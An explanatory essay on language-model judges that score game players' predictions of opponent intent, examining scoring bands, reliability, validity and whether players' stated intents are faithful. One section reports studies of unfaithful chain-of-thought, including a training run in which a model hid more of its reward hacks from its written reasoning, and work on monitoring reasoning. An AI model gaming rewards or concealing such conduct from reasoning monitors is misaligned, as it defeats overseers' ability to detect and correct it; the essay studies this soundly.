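# Language models as judges of predicted opponent intent: scoring bands, consistency and reliability

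## Predicting an opponent's intent, and the judge that scores the prediction

Researchers who build game players from language models often have each player write a sentence predicting what its opponent is trying to do. Some then give another language model this prediction and the opponent's own statement of its aim, and ask it to score the prediction from 0 to 1.

In a game of tic-tac-toe between two language models, one puts an X in the top right corner and records its reason as "placing X in (0,2) to block diagonal", where (0,2) is that corner. The other model, playing O, must guess the reason and writes "Prevent opponent's diagonal." A third model, which takes no part in the game, receives both phrases and scores how well the guess matches the recorded reason.

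*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training language models to play two-player games. A judge model scores a player's prediction of its opponent's intent, using the intent the opponent stated as the right answer. The judge is the base model from which both players started, run separately with its own prompt.

Scoring the predicted intent each turn assesses a model's reasoning separately from its moves, which counting wins does not do. A player can win without understanding its opponent's intent, because the opponent blundered or because sound general play was enough. It can also predict the intent correctly and then pick the wrong square. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, point out that win rate compresses pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck into a single number. This is a practical problem for anyone training a model, because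 a loss does not show whether the reasoning or the move that followed it was at fault.

That mark is hard to compute because the answers are free text. If players chose their opponent's aim from a list of five, a few lines of code could check the answer. The two phrases about the corner share only the word "diagonal", but most readers would say they mean nearly the same thing. A program that checked for identical text would fail the guess, and one that counted shared words would give it a low mark. The word-counting program would also give almost full marks to "placing X in (0,2) to build diagonal", which differs from the note by one word but states the opposite purpose.

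### The judge, the reference answer and the rubric

People could make these comparisons, but human raters are slow and expensive, and a training run needs a great many comparisons. Language models can replace them, an approach Zheng, Chiang and colleagues studied in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wanted to know which chatbot answers people prefer, and they had a set of 80 test questions and a website where visitors voted between the answers of two anonymous models. Most of the questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, so a rule-based grading program was extremely hard to write, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, didn't help. They had strong language models grade the answers instead, and called this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). Others had tried it earlier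 or were trying it at the same time, but it had not been studied systematically. *RubriX* (2026), which presents a fast model for this kind of grading, describes strong language models as the default evaluator for open-ended text.

A judge is a language model prompted to score a text. In the intent task, it scores how well two short statements match.

Zheng and colleagues distinguished three ways to use a judge and noted that they can be combined. The judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade with the help of a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the same three, as pairwise comparison, pointwise scoring and reference-guided scoring. The intent judge combines the last two by giving one prediction a single score, with one note as the reference.

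A judge that scores answers one at a time may miss small differences between them, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. But with pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, and a verdict that one guess is better than another doesn't show whether either is good.

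A reference answer is a text that the judge receives as the standard to grade against. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in second-language education, has four versions of one judge prompt, which differ in whether they include an expert's answer and whether the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Much of the judge's job becomes comparison when it has the expert's answer; otherwise it has to supply its own standard of good work.

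The difference is even larger in the intent task. A judge with the opponent's note only has to read two phrases and decide how close they are. Without the note, it would have to work out from the board why the opponent took the corner, which is the same problem the player was trying to solve.

A stated intent is an unusual reference answer because it leaves no room for valid alternatives. The prompt in *L2-Bench* tells the judge to treat the expert's answer as a guide and to bear in mind that there are valid alternatives, which suits teaching questions because they can have several good answers. But if an opponent wrote that they took a corner to block, "to set up a second threat" is the wrong prediction, even though it might be an excellent reason for the move.

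The rubric is the set of scoring instructions in the judge's prompt. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), on automatic exam marking, treats a rubric as stored judgment, because somebody has already decided what a good answer contains and how many points each part earns. Other rubrics describe score levels. *RubriX* explains that in Ragas, a software package for evaluating language models, the user describes each score, typically from 1 to 5, and the judge returns the score whose description fits best.

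Rubrics for intent work like rubrics with levels, except that each description covers a range of decimal scores, and the range and its description together are called a band. For instance, the band from 0.6 to 0.8 is for predictions that capture the main intent with minor differences. The rubric doesn't specify how many points the purpose of a move and its square are each worth, so when the guess about the corner leaves out (0,2), the judge has to decide how much to lower the score.

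### Two games with hidden cards

In tic-tac-toe, both players see the whole board, so only the reasons for a move are hidden. Two card games that recur in this research hide more information.

Kuhn poker is a simplified form of poker for two players, with a deck of only three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. There is one round of betting, in which a player may check (pass) or bet one more chip. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

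A player with the king makes a value bet, hoping that an opponent with the queen will call and lose another chip. A player with the jack, which cannot win if the cards are turned over, may bluff by making the same bet in the hope that the opponent will fold. The opponent knows that the bet is one or the other but cannot see which. Because the same action can have opposite intents, a player can predict every bet correctly and still misread the opponent.

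Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to lay out cards in five colours, each colour in order from 1 to 5. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. To give a hint to a teammate, a player names one colour or one number and points out all the cards in the teammate's hand that match. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that there are too few hints to tell players everything about the cards they need to play. Good players therefore also draw conclusions from a teammate's choice of one hint over another.

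In one example, a player learns that a card is red but isn't told its number. The card is a red 1, which is playable at once. The player can still work this out, because there would otherwise be little reason to mention the card.

### Theory of mind, first and second order

That player is using what psychologists call theory of mind, the capacity to ascribe beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. Bard and colleagues give the example of a driver who comes up behind a line of stopped cars. The driver cannot see the crossing, but thinks about why the others have stopped and concludes that somebody is walking across.

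First-order theory of mind is a belief about what is in another person's mind, such as "she told me about the red card because she wants me to play it." The guess about the corner in tic-tac-toe is also first-order. Second-order theory of mind is a belief about what another person believes about someone's mind, often one's own, such as "she expects me to take her hint as a request to play."

Hanabi players rely on second-order reasoning in a move called the finesse, which Bard and colleagues also describe. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl play in that order. Ann tells Carl that he holds a 2, and Carl will assume he can play it. But it is the red 2, and no red 1 has been played yet. Ben can see Carl's card and wonders why Ann would lead Carl into a mistake. The only sensible explanation is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, and that Ann expects him to play it before Carl's turn.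 The single hint gets both cards played if Ann has correctly predicted how Ben and Carl will interpret it.

Judges can score both first-order and second-order predictions if the players write down the relevant thoughts. In *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the judge scores first-order predictions by comparing the receiver's interpretation of a hint with the hinter's stated reason for giving it. It scores second-order predictions by comparing the interpretation the hinter expected with the receiver's actual one. In He and colleagues' work, players also write down what move they think the opponent expected from them.

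Predicting intent also matters outside games. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists deficient theory of mind as one of six ways a group of language-model agents within one organisation can fail. In this failure, agents act on wrong assumptions about what the others know or want, and coordination breaks down.

Wang and Liu refer to an ongoing debate over whether language models reason about minds or exploit surface cues in the test material. An intent score cannot settle this debate, because the judge grades the written prediction and has no access to the process that produced it.

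### Repeatability, agreement, calibration and validity

A judge is a measuring instrument, and "can it be trusted?" is several questions at once. A bathroom scale helps to separate them.

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same score when it gets the same prompt with the same two phrases again. A language model may give a different score, because it usually generates text with an element of chance. Repeatability is easy to check but proves little by itself, since a scale with a jammed needle also gives the same reading every time. Zheng and colleagues made a similar point about a related property, whether a verdict stays the same when two answers swap places in the prompt. They cautioned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy.

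To measure agreement, an intent judge can be compared with another model or with a person who reads the same pair of phrases. The choice matters because two judges that descend from one base model could share a fault and agree with each other when both are wrong. Reid and colleagues therefore advise anyone who uses a judge to collect a representative sample of human judgments first and test how closely the judge matches them.

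A judge is well calibrated if a given score stands for the same quality of match everywhere, as checked against human ratings. A score of 0.8 should mean the same in Kuhn poker as in tic-tac-toe, and the same from one judge as from another. A judge can give repeatable scores and still be poorly calibrated. Two judges could also put a hundred predictions in exactly the same order while one gives 0.9 wherever the other gives 0.7. Either judge could then be used to find out which player predicts better, but with a pass mark of 0.8, those predictions would pass with one judge and fail with the other.

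An instrument is valid if it measures the right thing. A scale can be excellent in every respect discussed so far and still be useless for finding out whether exercise is turning fat into muscle, because weight does not show it. Reid and colleagues ask whether a method measures what its users intend and whether they can trust the conclusions they draw for their own purposes, so the same instrument can be valid for one use and not for another. They give the hypothetical example of a coordination test that counts messages in which agents express agreement, a count that could be perfectly accurate even if the agents got nothing done.

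Researchers use intent scores to assess how well a player understands its opponent, but the judge measures how close the player's guess is in meaning to the opponent's note. The score may not reflect the player's understanding if the note did not give the real reason for the move, or if the guess was so vague that it would have fitted almost any note.

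## How the judge produces a score, step by step

Strat-Reasoner gives each player one score per turn for how well it has understood its opponent. The players alternate, so the opponent usually moves on the turns before and after turn t. The score for turn t depends on what the players wrote or did on turns t-1, t and t+1.

### What each player writes down

On its turn, a player thinks in free text and then fills in a short form. He and colleagues put the free text first because a rigid format can make a model reason worse. Four fields of the form matter for the score:

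- OpponentIntent: what the player believes the opponent was trying to do at turn t-1.
- OpponentPrediction: the move that the player believes the opponent expects from it now, at turn t.
- MyIntent: what the player itself is trying to do at turn t.
- MyPrediction: the move that the player expects from the opponent at turn t+1.

The form also has a field for the chosen move, and the player has to give a reason for each belief. The judge compares only certain fields, so the reasons don't affect the score.

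He and colleagues print a complete turn from a game of tic-tac-toe. X holds two squares in the middle row, and O has just taken (0,2), which gives it both top corners. The model playing X writes several hundred words of reasoning and then fills in the form. Its OpponentIntent is "To complete a row or diagonal" and its MyIntent is "Finish the middle row". It then wins by playing (1,2), the last square in that row. Only a few short phrases of this text can reach the judge.

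The judge uses a player's MyIntent to mark the guess the opponent makes about it one turn later, but the player earns no points for it. The judge compares MyPrediction with the opponent's next move, and also uses it to mark the opponent's guess about what the player expected.

### Three comparisons and their mean

Only the training program can read both players' forms. He and colleagues took this arrangement from earlier work on training several agents together, in which the training algorithm may use information that the agents lack when they act. They treat an opponent's reasoning like any other hidden part of the game.

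An invented game shows what the program does with the forms. X takes the centre, O takes the top left corner, and X takes the top right corner, which threatens a diagonal. At turn 4, O blocks the diagonal at the bottom left corner (2,0). O now has two squares in the left column, so X blocks it at (1,0).

| What O wrote at turn 4 | What the judge compares it with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpponentIntent: "threaten the diagonal" | X's MyIntent at turn 3: "build a diagonal through the centre" | 0.9 |
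| OpponentPrediction: "O will take a corner" | X's MyPrediction at turn 3: "O blocks the diagonal at (2,0)" | 0.5 |
| MyPrediction: "X blocks the left column at (1,0)" | X's actual move at turn 5: (1,0) | 1.0 |

The CoT score for the turn is the mean of the three matches, each of which lies between 0 and 1:

CoT score = (intent match + expectation match + next-move match) / 3

For O's turn this gives (0.9 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.8.

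Very different turns can have the same mean. A player that scores 0.8 on all three comparisons averages 0.8, and so does one that scores 0.4 on the opponent's intent and 1.0 on the other two. A player that gets the intent completely wrong (a score of 0) still averages 0.67 if its other two answers are perfect.

The CoT score only partly measures how well a player understands intent, because just one of the three comparisons is about intent. The other two are about moves, which a player can often predict without any insight into its opponent. In the invented game, X had to play (1,0) or lose on the next turn. Any competent player would have predicted that, so the 1.0 in the last row mostly shows that O knows how to play tic-tac-toe. The separate intent match would be more informative, but the training uses only the mean.

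General skill is less help with the comparison of expectations. In the printed game, X wrote that O expected X to complete the middle row. But O had just left that row open, which suggests that O hadn't seen the threat. If O's form named another square, X's guess was wrong, even though completing the row was the best move.

The formula also needs an opponent turn before and after the one being scored. On the first turn of a game, the opponent hasn't written anything yet, so only the next-move match is possible. On the last turn, there is no next move to match. In the printed game, for example, X predicted on its winning move that O would reply "Blocking by placing O in (1,2)", but the game was over and X had just taken that square.

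He and colleagues do not explain how they score such turns. This matters little in a long game, but a hand of Kuhn poker has at most three actions: a check, a bet, and a call or fold. In a three-action hand, only the bet has an opponent's turn both before and after it, and in shorter hands no turn does. If a missing comparison counted as zero, a perfect player could score at most 0.33 on the first turn of a hand and 0.67 on the last. If the program left it out of the mean, the same player would score 1.0 on both.

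### What the judge reads

The judge's prompt first describes the model as an agent that specialises in semantic analysis and intent recognition. It then briefly describes the game and sets the task, which is to evaluate how accurately one player's prediction matches the opponent's "actual stated intent". Next, it lists four scoring bands, which run from a completely wrong prediction to an exact match. Finally, it requires the judge to return a decimal between 0.0 and 1.0 inside a pair of answer tags, without an explanation.

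He and colleagues print one such prompt for each of their three training games, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and MiniHanabi, a reduced form of Hanabi. The bands have identical wording in all three, and only the brief text about the game changes. The tic-tac-toe version mentions two players who take turns and reason about each other's intentions, but leaves out the board and the rule for winning, so the judge needs prior knowledge of both. The Kuhn poker version mentions the three cards and the single round of betting, and gives bluffing and betting for value as examples of intents. The Hanabi version explains that players cannot see their own hands, and its examples of intent include the reason for a hint.

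The judge's instruction is to compare a prediction with a stated intent. This wording fits the comparison of intents best, since the other two comparisons in the CoT score are each between two moves, though all three prompts mention that players also predict actions. The printed prompts also don't show where the two texts are inserted or how the judge would know which comparison it is making.

The prompt leaves out the position on the board, the cards, the earlier moves and the players' longer reasoning. He and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the judge can compare the two phrases using only the rules of the game, without processing a long context. That is probably right for many pairs. For example, the judge doesn't need to see the board to tell that "threaten the diagonal" and "build a diagonal through the centre" are close.

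Other pairs are harder to compare without seeing the game. In Hanabi, "play my newest card" and "play the red 1" may be the same action, but only someone who can see the hand would know. The judge also cannot notice when a guess is impossible. In the printed game, X thought that O might be trying to complete a diagonal, but both diagonals run through the centre, which X already held. If O had made the same mistake and written "complete a diagonal", the judge would have had good reason to give a high score. That score would be correct under the task's rules, because the judge only has to compare the two notes, not check them against the board.

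The judge returns only a number, so there is no record of how it arrived at the score. In the invented game, the guess "O will take a corner" got 0.5 against "O blocks the diagonal at (2,0)". The judge might have lowered the score because the guess didn't specify the corner, or because it left out the purpose of the move. A researcher would need to know which in order to improve the rubric. The judge also can't decline to give a score, even if an opponent's note says only "to win".

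### Why a small model might be enough

The base model, Qwen3-4B, is both the judge and the starting point for the players. It is a small open language model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters. Training uses low-rank adaptation, which adds small sets of weights to the players and leaves the original weights unchanged. The judge runs without the added weights, so it stays the same while the players change.

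One reason for the choice is that an outside judge would be another model to run or pay for, and training on MiniHanabi already takes about 100 hours on two graphics processors. He and colleagues also argue that the task is easy enough for a small model, because it compares one pair of short texts at a time and doesn't have to decide which of two whole games was better played. They add that five other models gave similar scores to one tic-tac-toe pair.

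This argument is convincing for paraphrases. A model that plays poker badly can still recognise that "he is bluffing" and "betting with a weak hand to make me fold" mean the same thing. The argument is weaker for pairs like "the red 1" and "the newest card", which are hard to compare because the context is missing. A larger model wouldn't have that context either, though it might be better at recognising that the two phrases could refer to the same card.

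He et al. also point out that the judge works in a separate context from the players, which reduces the risk that it favours the player's own reasoning. The judge doesn't see the several hundred words of reasoning that led to the player's guess. But it still has the weights that both players started from, so if Qwen3-4B tends to misinterpret a certain phrase, the player that writes it and the judge that reads it may misinterpret it in the same way.

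### Two scores for every hint

LLM-Hanabi, the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, applies the same idea to a cooperative game played by five models, but only to the hints they give. A player that gives a hint also writes down its rationale and a forecast of how the receiver will understand the hint. The receiver's prompt then repeats the hint, with a question about why the teammate gave it. The receiver writes down its interpretation and is supposed to base its next action on it.

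After the game, a judge gives two scores from 0 to 10. It compares the receiver's interpretation with the rationale to produce the first-order score, and with the forecast to produce the second-order score.

Suppose a player hints at a red card because it is the red 1 and can be played at once, and forecasts that the receiver will play it. The receiver writes, "This card is valuable, so I should keep it." The receiver's first-order score will be low because it misread the hint, and the hinter's second-order score will be low because its forecast was wrong. Both comparisons use the receiver's interpretation, so a single odd one can lower both scores.

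"Second-order" also means something different in LLM-Hanabi than in Strat-Reasoner. In Strat-Reasoner, a player guesses which move its opponent expects from it, while in LLM-Hanabi, the hinter predicts what a teammate will think the hint was for. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so their second-order scores are not comparable.

Liang and colleagues average the first-order and second-order scores. On a 100-point scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest average of the 14 models, 78.14, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 77.68. But DeepSeek-R1 was better at interpreting hints, with a first-order score of 87.05 against 83.81. GPT-4.1 led overall because its forecasts had a higher second-order score, 72.46 against 68.31. Ranking the models by their average would therefore wrongly suggest that GPT-4.1 was better at reading a teammate's intent.

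All 14 models had higher first-order than second-order scores. The gap was largest for the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which got 61.98 for interpretations and 20.71 for forecasts. Liang and colleagues conclude that models are much better at interpreting a hint than at predicting how somebody else will interpret it. That may well be true, but the scores support it only if the judge was equally strict in both comparisons. Readers can't check this because the paper includes the players' prompts but not the judge's, and doesn't name the judge model. They also can't tell what a 7 means or whether the judge was given the receiver's cards.

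Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may introduce bias and that the quality of its scores depends on how well it reasons. They recommend that future work involve people in the assessment but report no human check of their own.

### Rating an explanation without an answer key

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also uses a judge to study intent in games. Its judge reads one agent's explanation of its own move and rates which motives the explanation expresses, rather than comparing two texts. The benchmark has 24 games, including Kuhn poker, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

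This judge receives more information about the game than the one in Strat-Reasoner. Its input is the name of the game, the round, the public record of moves, any messages between the players, the agent's action, and the agent's explanation of up to 120 tokens (words or parts of words). The judge then gives eight ratings from 0 to 1. Five are for motives: cooperation, self-interest, reciprocity, punishment and forgiveness. The other three are for planning ahead, intent to deceive, and how explicitly the agent reasons about its opponent.

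On every scale, 0 means that nothing in the explanation supports the rating, 0.5 means that the support is weak or ambiguous, and 1 means that the support is explicit and relevant to the decision. For each rating, the judge must quote the words that best support it, or write "N/A" if there are none. This makes a rating much easier to check than a bare decimal, because a reader can decide whether the quoted words support it.

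The judge can also mark a case as uncertain, and is instructed to do so when an explanation is empty, generic or too thin to rate. It is also instructed to report an overall level of confidence. If an agent wrote only "to win", this judge would probably mark the case as uncertain, whereas the judge in Strat-Reasoner would have to score the match as if the explanation were informative.

But these ratings cannot show whether an agent understood its opponent. The scale for reasoning about the opponent measures whether the explanation includes a theory of what the other player is doing, but the procedure doesn't test whether that theory is correct. A Kuhn poker player might call a bet and explain that the opponent often bluffs with a jack. That explanation could get a 1 on this scale even if the opponent had the king and never bluffed. The judges in Strat-Reasoner and LLM-Hanabi would compare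 such a guess with what the opponent wrote, which is the main advantage of having a reference answer.

The same score can mean different things in different papers. Strat-Reasoner gives 0.5 to a partly correct prediction, while M3-Bench gives it to a motive that the explanation only hints at.

Rating each motive on its own scale can show changes that a single score would miss. Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round game between two models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1, in which both players choose each round to cooperate or defect. A player always does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated the cooperative motive in its explanations at 88 in the first three rounds, 71 in the next six and 28 in the last. The ratings for self-interest were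 34, 63 and 94. The explanations began to change well before the moves did, and in the middle rounds both motives were fairly strong.

The procedure is also more expensive because Xie and colleagues run Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model than Qwen3-4B, five times on every explanation. A program rejects answers with missing fields or impossible numbers and gives the judge up to two more attempts. The final rating on each scale is the median of the valid runs. If fewer than three of the five runs are valid, the record still counts towards the results but is flagged as unreliable.

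Of the three systems, only M3-Bench compares its judge with human raters. Three experts annotated a sample of 200 episodes, and Xie and colleagues report "strong agreement" between the judge and the experts' consensus, with most disagreements on borderline categories of messages. They do not give a figure for this agreement or break it down by scale, so it is hard to know how reliable the judge's ratings of intent are.

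The paper gives one precise figure for agreement, but it covers two human annotators and not the judge. The annotators sorted players' messages into types such as threats and promises, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

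## Whether stated intent is the right answer

A judge that compares a prediction with the opponent's note treats the note as a correct statement of the intent behind the move. The argument for this is that the opponent wrote down what it was trying to do, and the note is specific enough to compare with a guess, so a player whose guess matches the note has understood the opponent.

Every part of this argument can fail.

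### Stated, operative and inferred intent

Stated intent is the aim a player wrote down for a turn. Operative intent is the aim that produced the move, whether or not the player wrote it down. Inferred intent is the aim a competent observer would attribute to the player after seeing the move.

Stated and operative intent can differ even when the stated aim makes sense. Suppose X holds two squares in the middle column of a tic-tac-toe board. O takes the third, at the top, and writes "block the middle column". But O has been filling the free squares in order from the top left and would have gone there anyway. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason they did it.

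In this example, a researcher could also test the intent by moving one of X's pieces so that there is nothing to block, then checking whether O still takes the same square. If it does, O probably did not choose the square in order to block. The test works for both people and language models, and it can be used without first deciding whether a language model has intentions in the full human sense.

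Inferred intent can differ from the other two even if the player is honest and knows its own intent. Under optimal play in Kuhn poker, a player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, and never with the queen. An opponent who holds the queen and faces a bet should therefore infer a value bet, and will be right three times out of four. In the remaining cases, the player was bluffing and wrote "bluff", so the judge will give the guess a low score, even though nobody who saw only the bet could have made a better one.

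### How far written reasoning reflects what drives an answer

Neither He and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested whether their players' notes reflect operative intent. The evidence comes from other tasks, mainly question answering and programming, so applying it to games is an extrapolation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning would have misled a reader about why the model chose its answer.

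These percentages are not estimates for game notes. Training may have taught a model not to rely on hints in exam questions, or not to discuss them, whereas a player is supposed to write about threats on the board.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or older than another, then asked the question the other way round. Some models answered yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer, so at least one of the arguments must have been a rationalisation. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. Unfaithful reasoning seems much rarer on ordinary questions than on questions with planted hints, and it depends heavily on the model. The players in Strat-Reasoner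 are small models that reason at length, so it is hard to say where they would fall in this range.

Training can also change what a model discloses. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

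Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less, when it was probably cheating more. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline. Even under the pressure, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end.

Exposing written reasoning to graders does not always make it less informative. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had seen the written reasoning of several of its models during training, and investigated whether this had happened. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* weighed the evidence that the exposure had done no damage and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

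In Strat-Reasoner, a player's reward does not depend on which aim it states, so training does not directly reward hiding the real one. The Google result is still a reason not to treat the notes as fixed facts, because it shows that a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour can move in opposite directions during training.

A clear, well-written note is no more likely to be true. Bronson Schoen of Apollo argued in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that garbled reasoning can be a better sign than polished reasoning, because training pressure on the text tends to smooth it out. The notes in these games are short and tidy partly because the prompts require it.

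### When the player writes the note

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the model writes its move first, it may then produce whatever explanation best fits that move.

In the tic-tac-toe turn that He and colleagues print, the Strat-Reasoner player decided on its move before it stated its intent. The form puts MyIntent before the chosen move, and the whole form comes before the final answer, which seems the right order for an intention. However, the player filled in the form only after writing free text that ends with "Therefore, the correct move is X(1,2)." Its note, "Finish the middle row", summarizes that decision. The summary appears accurate, because the player had noticed several times in the free text that the square would complete the row.

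The player's reason for this intent is less accurate. It wrote that it was going for a quick win "while countering threats", but O was one square away from completing the top row, and X's move left that square open. The move countered the threat only by ending the game. The judge doesn't see the phrase about countering threats, but the player wrote it in the same sentence as the note that the judge does use.

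He and colleagues call reasoning "the actual driver of complex behaviors" when they explain why it is worth scoring, though their formal description of the game says that the step from reasoning to action is not deterministic, so the same reasoning can lead to different moves. Both can be true, since a cause may only make a move more likely. But none of the three comparisons in the CoT score checks a player's intent against that player's own move. If a player wrote "block the left column" and then played somewhere else, the judge would still use the note as the right answer. Checking for such contradictions would take little extra work, although it would catch only the most obvious false notes.

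The order is less favourable in LLM-Hanabi. The prompt asks for a chain of thought, then a reply in a fixed format that puts the action before the rationale for a hint. The player has already named the teammate and the colour or number when it writes the rationale, so the rationale may be an after-the-fact justification of the hint.

The response format also puts the receiver's interpretation after its action, although the prompt tells the receiver to base its decision on that interpretation. A receiver that has just chosen to play its newest card will naturally write that its teammate wanted it to play that card. Both texts the judge compares may therefore have been adapted to fit moves already written down. The earlier chain of thought reduces this risk if it contains the real reasons, but the judge scores only the short statements.

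### The case for private notes

Players have little reason to lie in these notes. A poker player that writes "bluff" reveals nothing to its opponent, who never reads the note. Hanabi players all want the same result, so they have nobody to deceive, which is partly why Liang and colleagues chose the game.

The notes can also contain information that the moves lack, such as whether a bet in Kuhn poker was a bluff. He et al. argue for using the opponent's thoughts in training because these thoughts contain strategic information that the result of the game does not capture.

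Work outside games supports the idea that a model's written reasoning reveals its intent. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that reading this reasoning can be far more effective for catching reward hacks in programming tasks than looking at the model's actions and outputs alone. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes OpenAI's models as quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave. Such models have even less reason to hide an ordinary game plan, such as blocking a diagonal.

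Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this openness may be fragile under different training procedures or as models grow. *astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. However, these results concern behaviour that a model might have a motive to hide, and most aims in a board game are harmless.

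LLM-Hanabi provides some evidence that stated rationales reflect real intent. Across its 14 models, the game score had a correlation of 0.76 with the first-order score, which measures how well receivers interpreted the rationales, and 0.58 with the second-order score. These correlations would be odd if the rationales had nothing to do with how the models played. But general ability could also explain them. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, and a more capable model probably writes clearer rationales, interprets them better and plays better.

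The defence is convincing about lying, but much weaker against the possibility that a player doesn't know why it moved. A model with no motive to deceive can still write down a plausible aim that played no part in its move, and the experiment with planted hints is a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

### One move, several true descriptions

Even a player that knows exactly why it moved has to choose how to describe its aim. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the people in the house. All four descriptions are true of one action, and each explains the one before it.

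Moves in a game have the same structure. In the invented tic-tac-toe game of the previous section, X threatened to complete a diagonal and O replied at the bottom left corner. O could truthfully have written any of these notes:

| Description of O's move | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "take the bottom left corner" | why O wanted the corner |
| "block X's diagonal" | very little, since only one square would do |
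| "stop X from winning next turn" | which line O had to block |
| "avoid losing" | almost everything, since it fits most sensible moves |

Suppose O writes "avoid losing" and X guesses "O is blocking my diagonal." X has read the move correctly and in more detail than O described it. If O instead writes "block X's diagonal" and X guesses "O wants to avoid losing," X may have understood nothing except that O is trying to play well. A judge that scores only how close two phrases are in meaning could give both guesses the same score, although the first shows much more understanding.

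Some true descriptions of a move are not steps towards the same goal. O's move also gave it two squares in the left column, so "threaten the left column" is true as well. Anscombe argued that an action is intentional under some of its descriptions and not under others. The man at the pump also casts a shadow, but he isn't pumping in order to do that. The board looks the same whether O wanted to threaten the column or just happened to do so. If O wanted both the block and the threat but wrote down only the block, a guess about the column will get a low score even though it names a real aim.

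Having two aims is normal in Hanabi. In the finesse described earlier, Ann tells Carl about his 2 so that Ben will play the red 1 and Carl can then play the red 2. If her rationale mentions only Ben, Carl's interpretation, "she wants me to play my 2", will look like a misreading even though it is half of her plan.

A player may also have no particular aim. When only one square is left in tic-tac-toe, for example, the player has to take it. Strat-Reasoner's prompt still requires an intent, because the model must complete every field in brackets. According to the prompt, a response in the wrong format means an immediate loss, and training adds a small reward of 0.05 for correct formatting. A player that moved more or less at random would therefore still have an incentive to write something that sounds like a purpose.

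The player making the prediction faces the same choice between descriptions. In the printed game, X considered in its free text whether O had taken the top right corner to stop X from completing a line, to build a diagonal, to complete a row or column, or to create a threat. The form had room for one short answer, and X wrote "To complete a row or diagonal". The "or" covers two possible notes, but the answer doesn't show how unsure X was, because a reader of the form can't tell that X had also considered a block.

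### Good scores for wrong readings, and bad scores for right ones

A note can contain a mistake about the game and still be a good answer, but it fails as an answer when the player is wrong about its own thinking. In the printed game, X expected O to reply on a square that was already taken. This was a blunder, but if X really did expect it, an opponent who predicted this would have understood X well.

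Suppose a Kuhn poker player always bets when it acts first, whatever its card. It gets the jack, bets, and writes "bluff to make the opponent fold", the standard explanation for such a bet. Its opponent holds the queen and guesses "bluffing with a weak hand". The judge gives the guess 0.9 because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. But the player would have bet with any card, so the opponent has guessed the standard explanation without identifying the habit that produced the bet.

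That habit matters for the next hand. Against a player who always bets first, an opponent with the queen faces the jack half the time and the king half the time. The pot already contains three chips and a call costs one, so calling gains one chip on average compared with folding:

½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1

Against an optimal player, only a quarter of the bets that the queen faces are bluffs, and calling gains nothing on average:

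¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0

An opponent that understood the player would call every time, but the score of 0.9 doesn't show whether the opponent has learned to do so.

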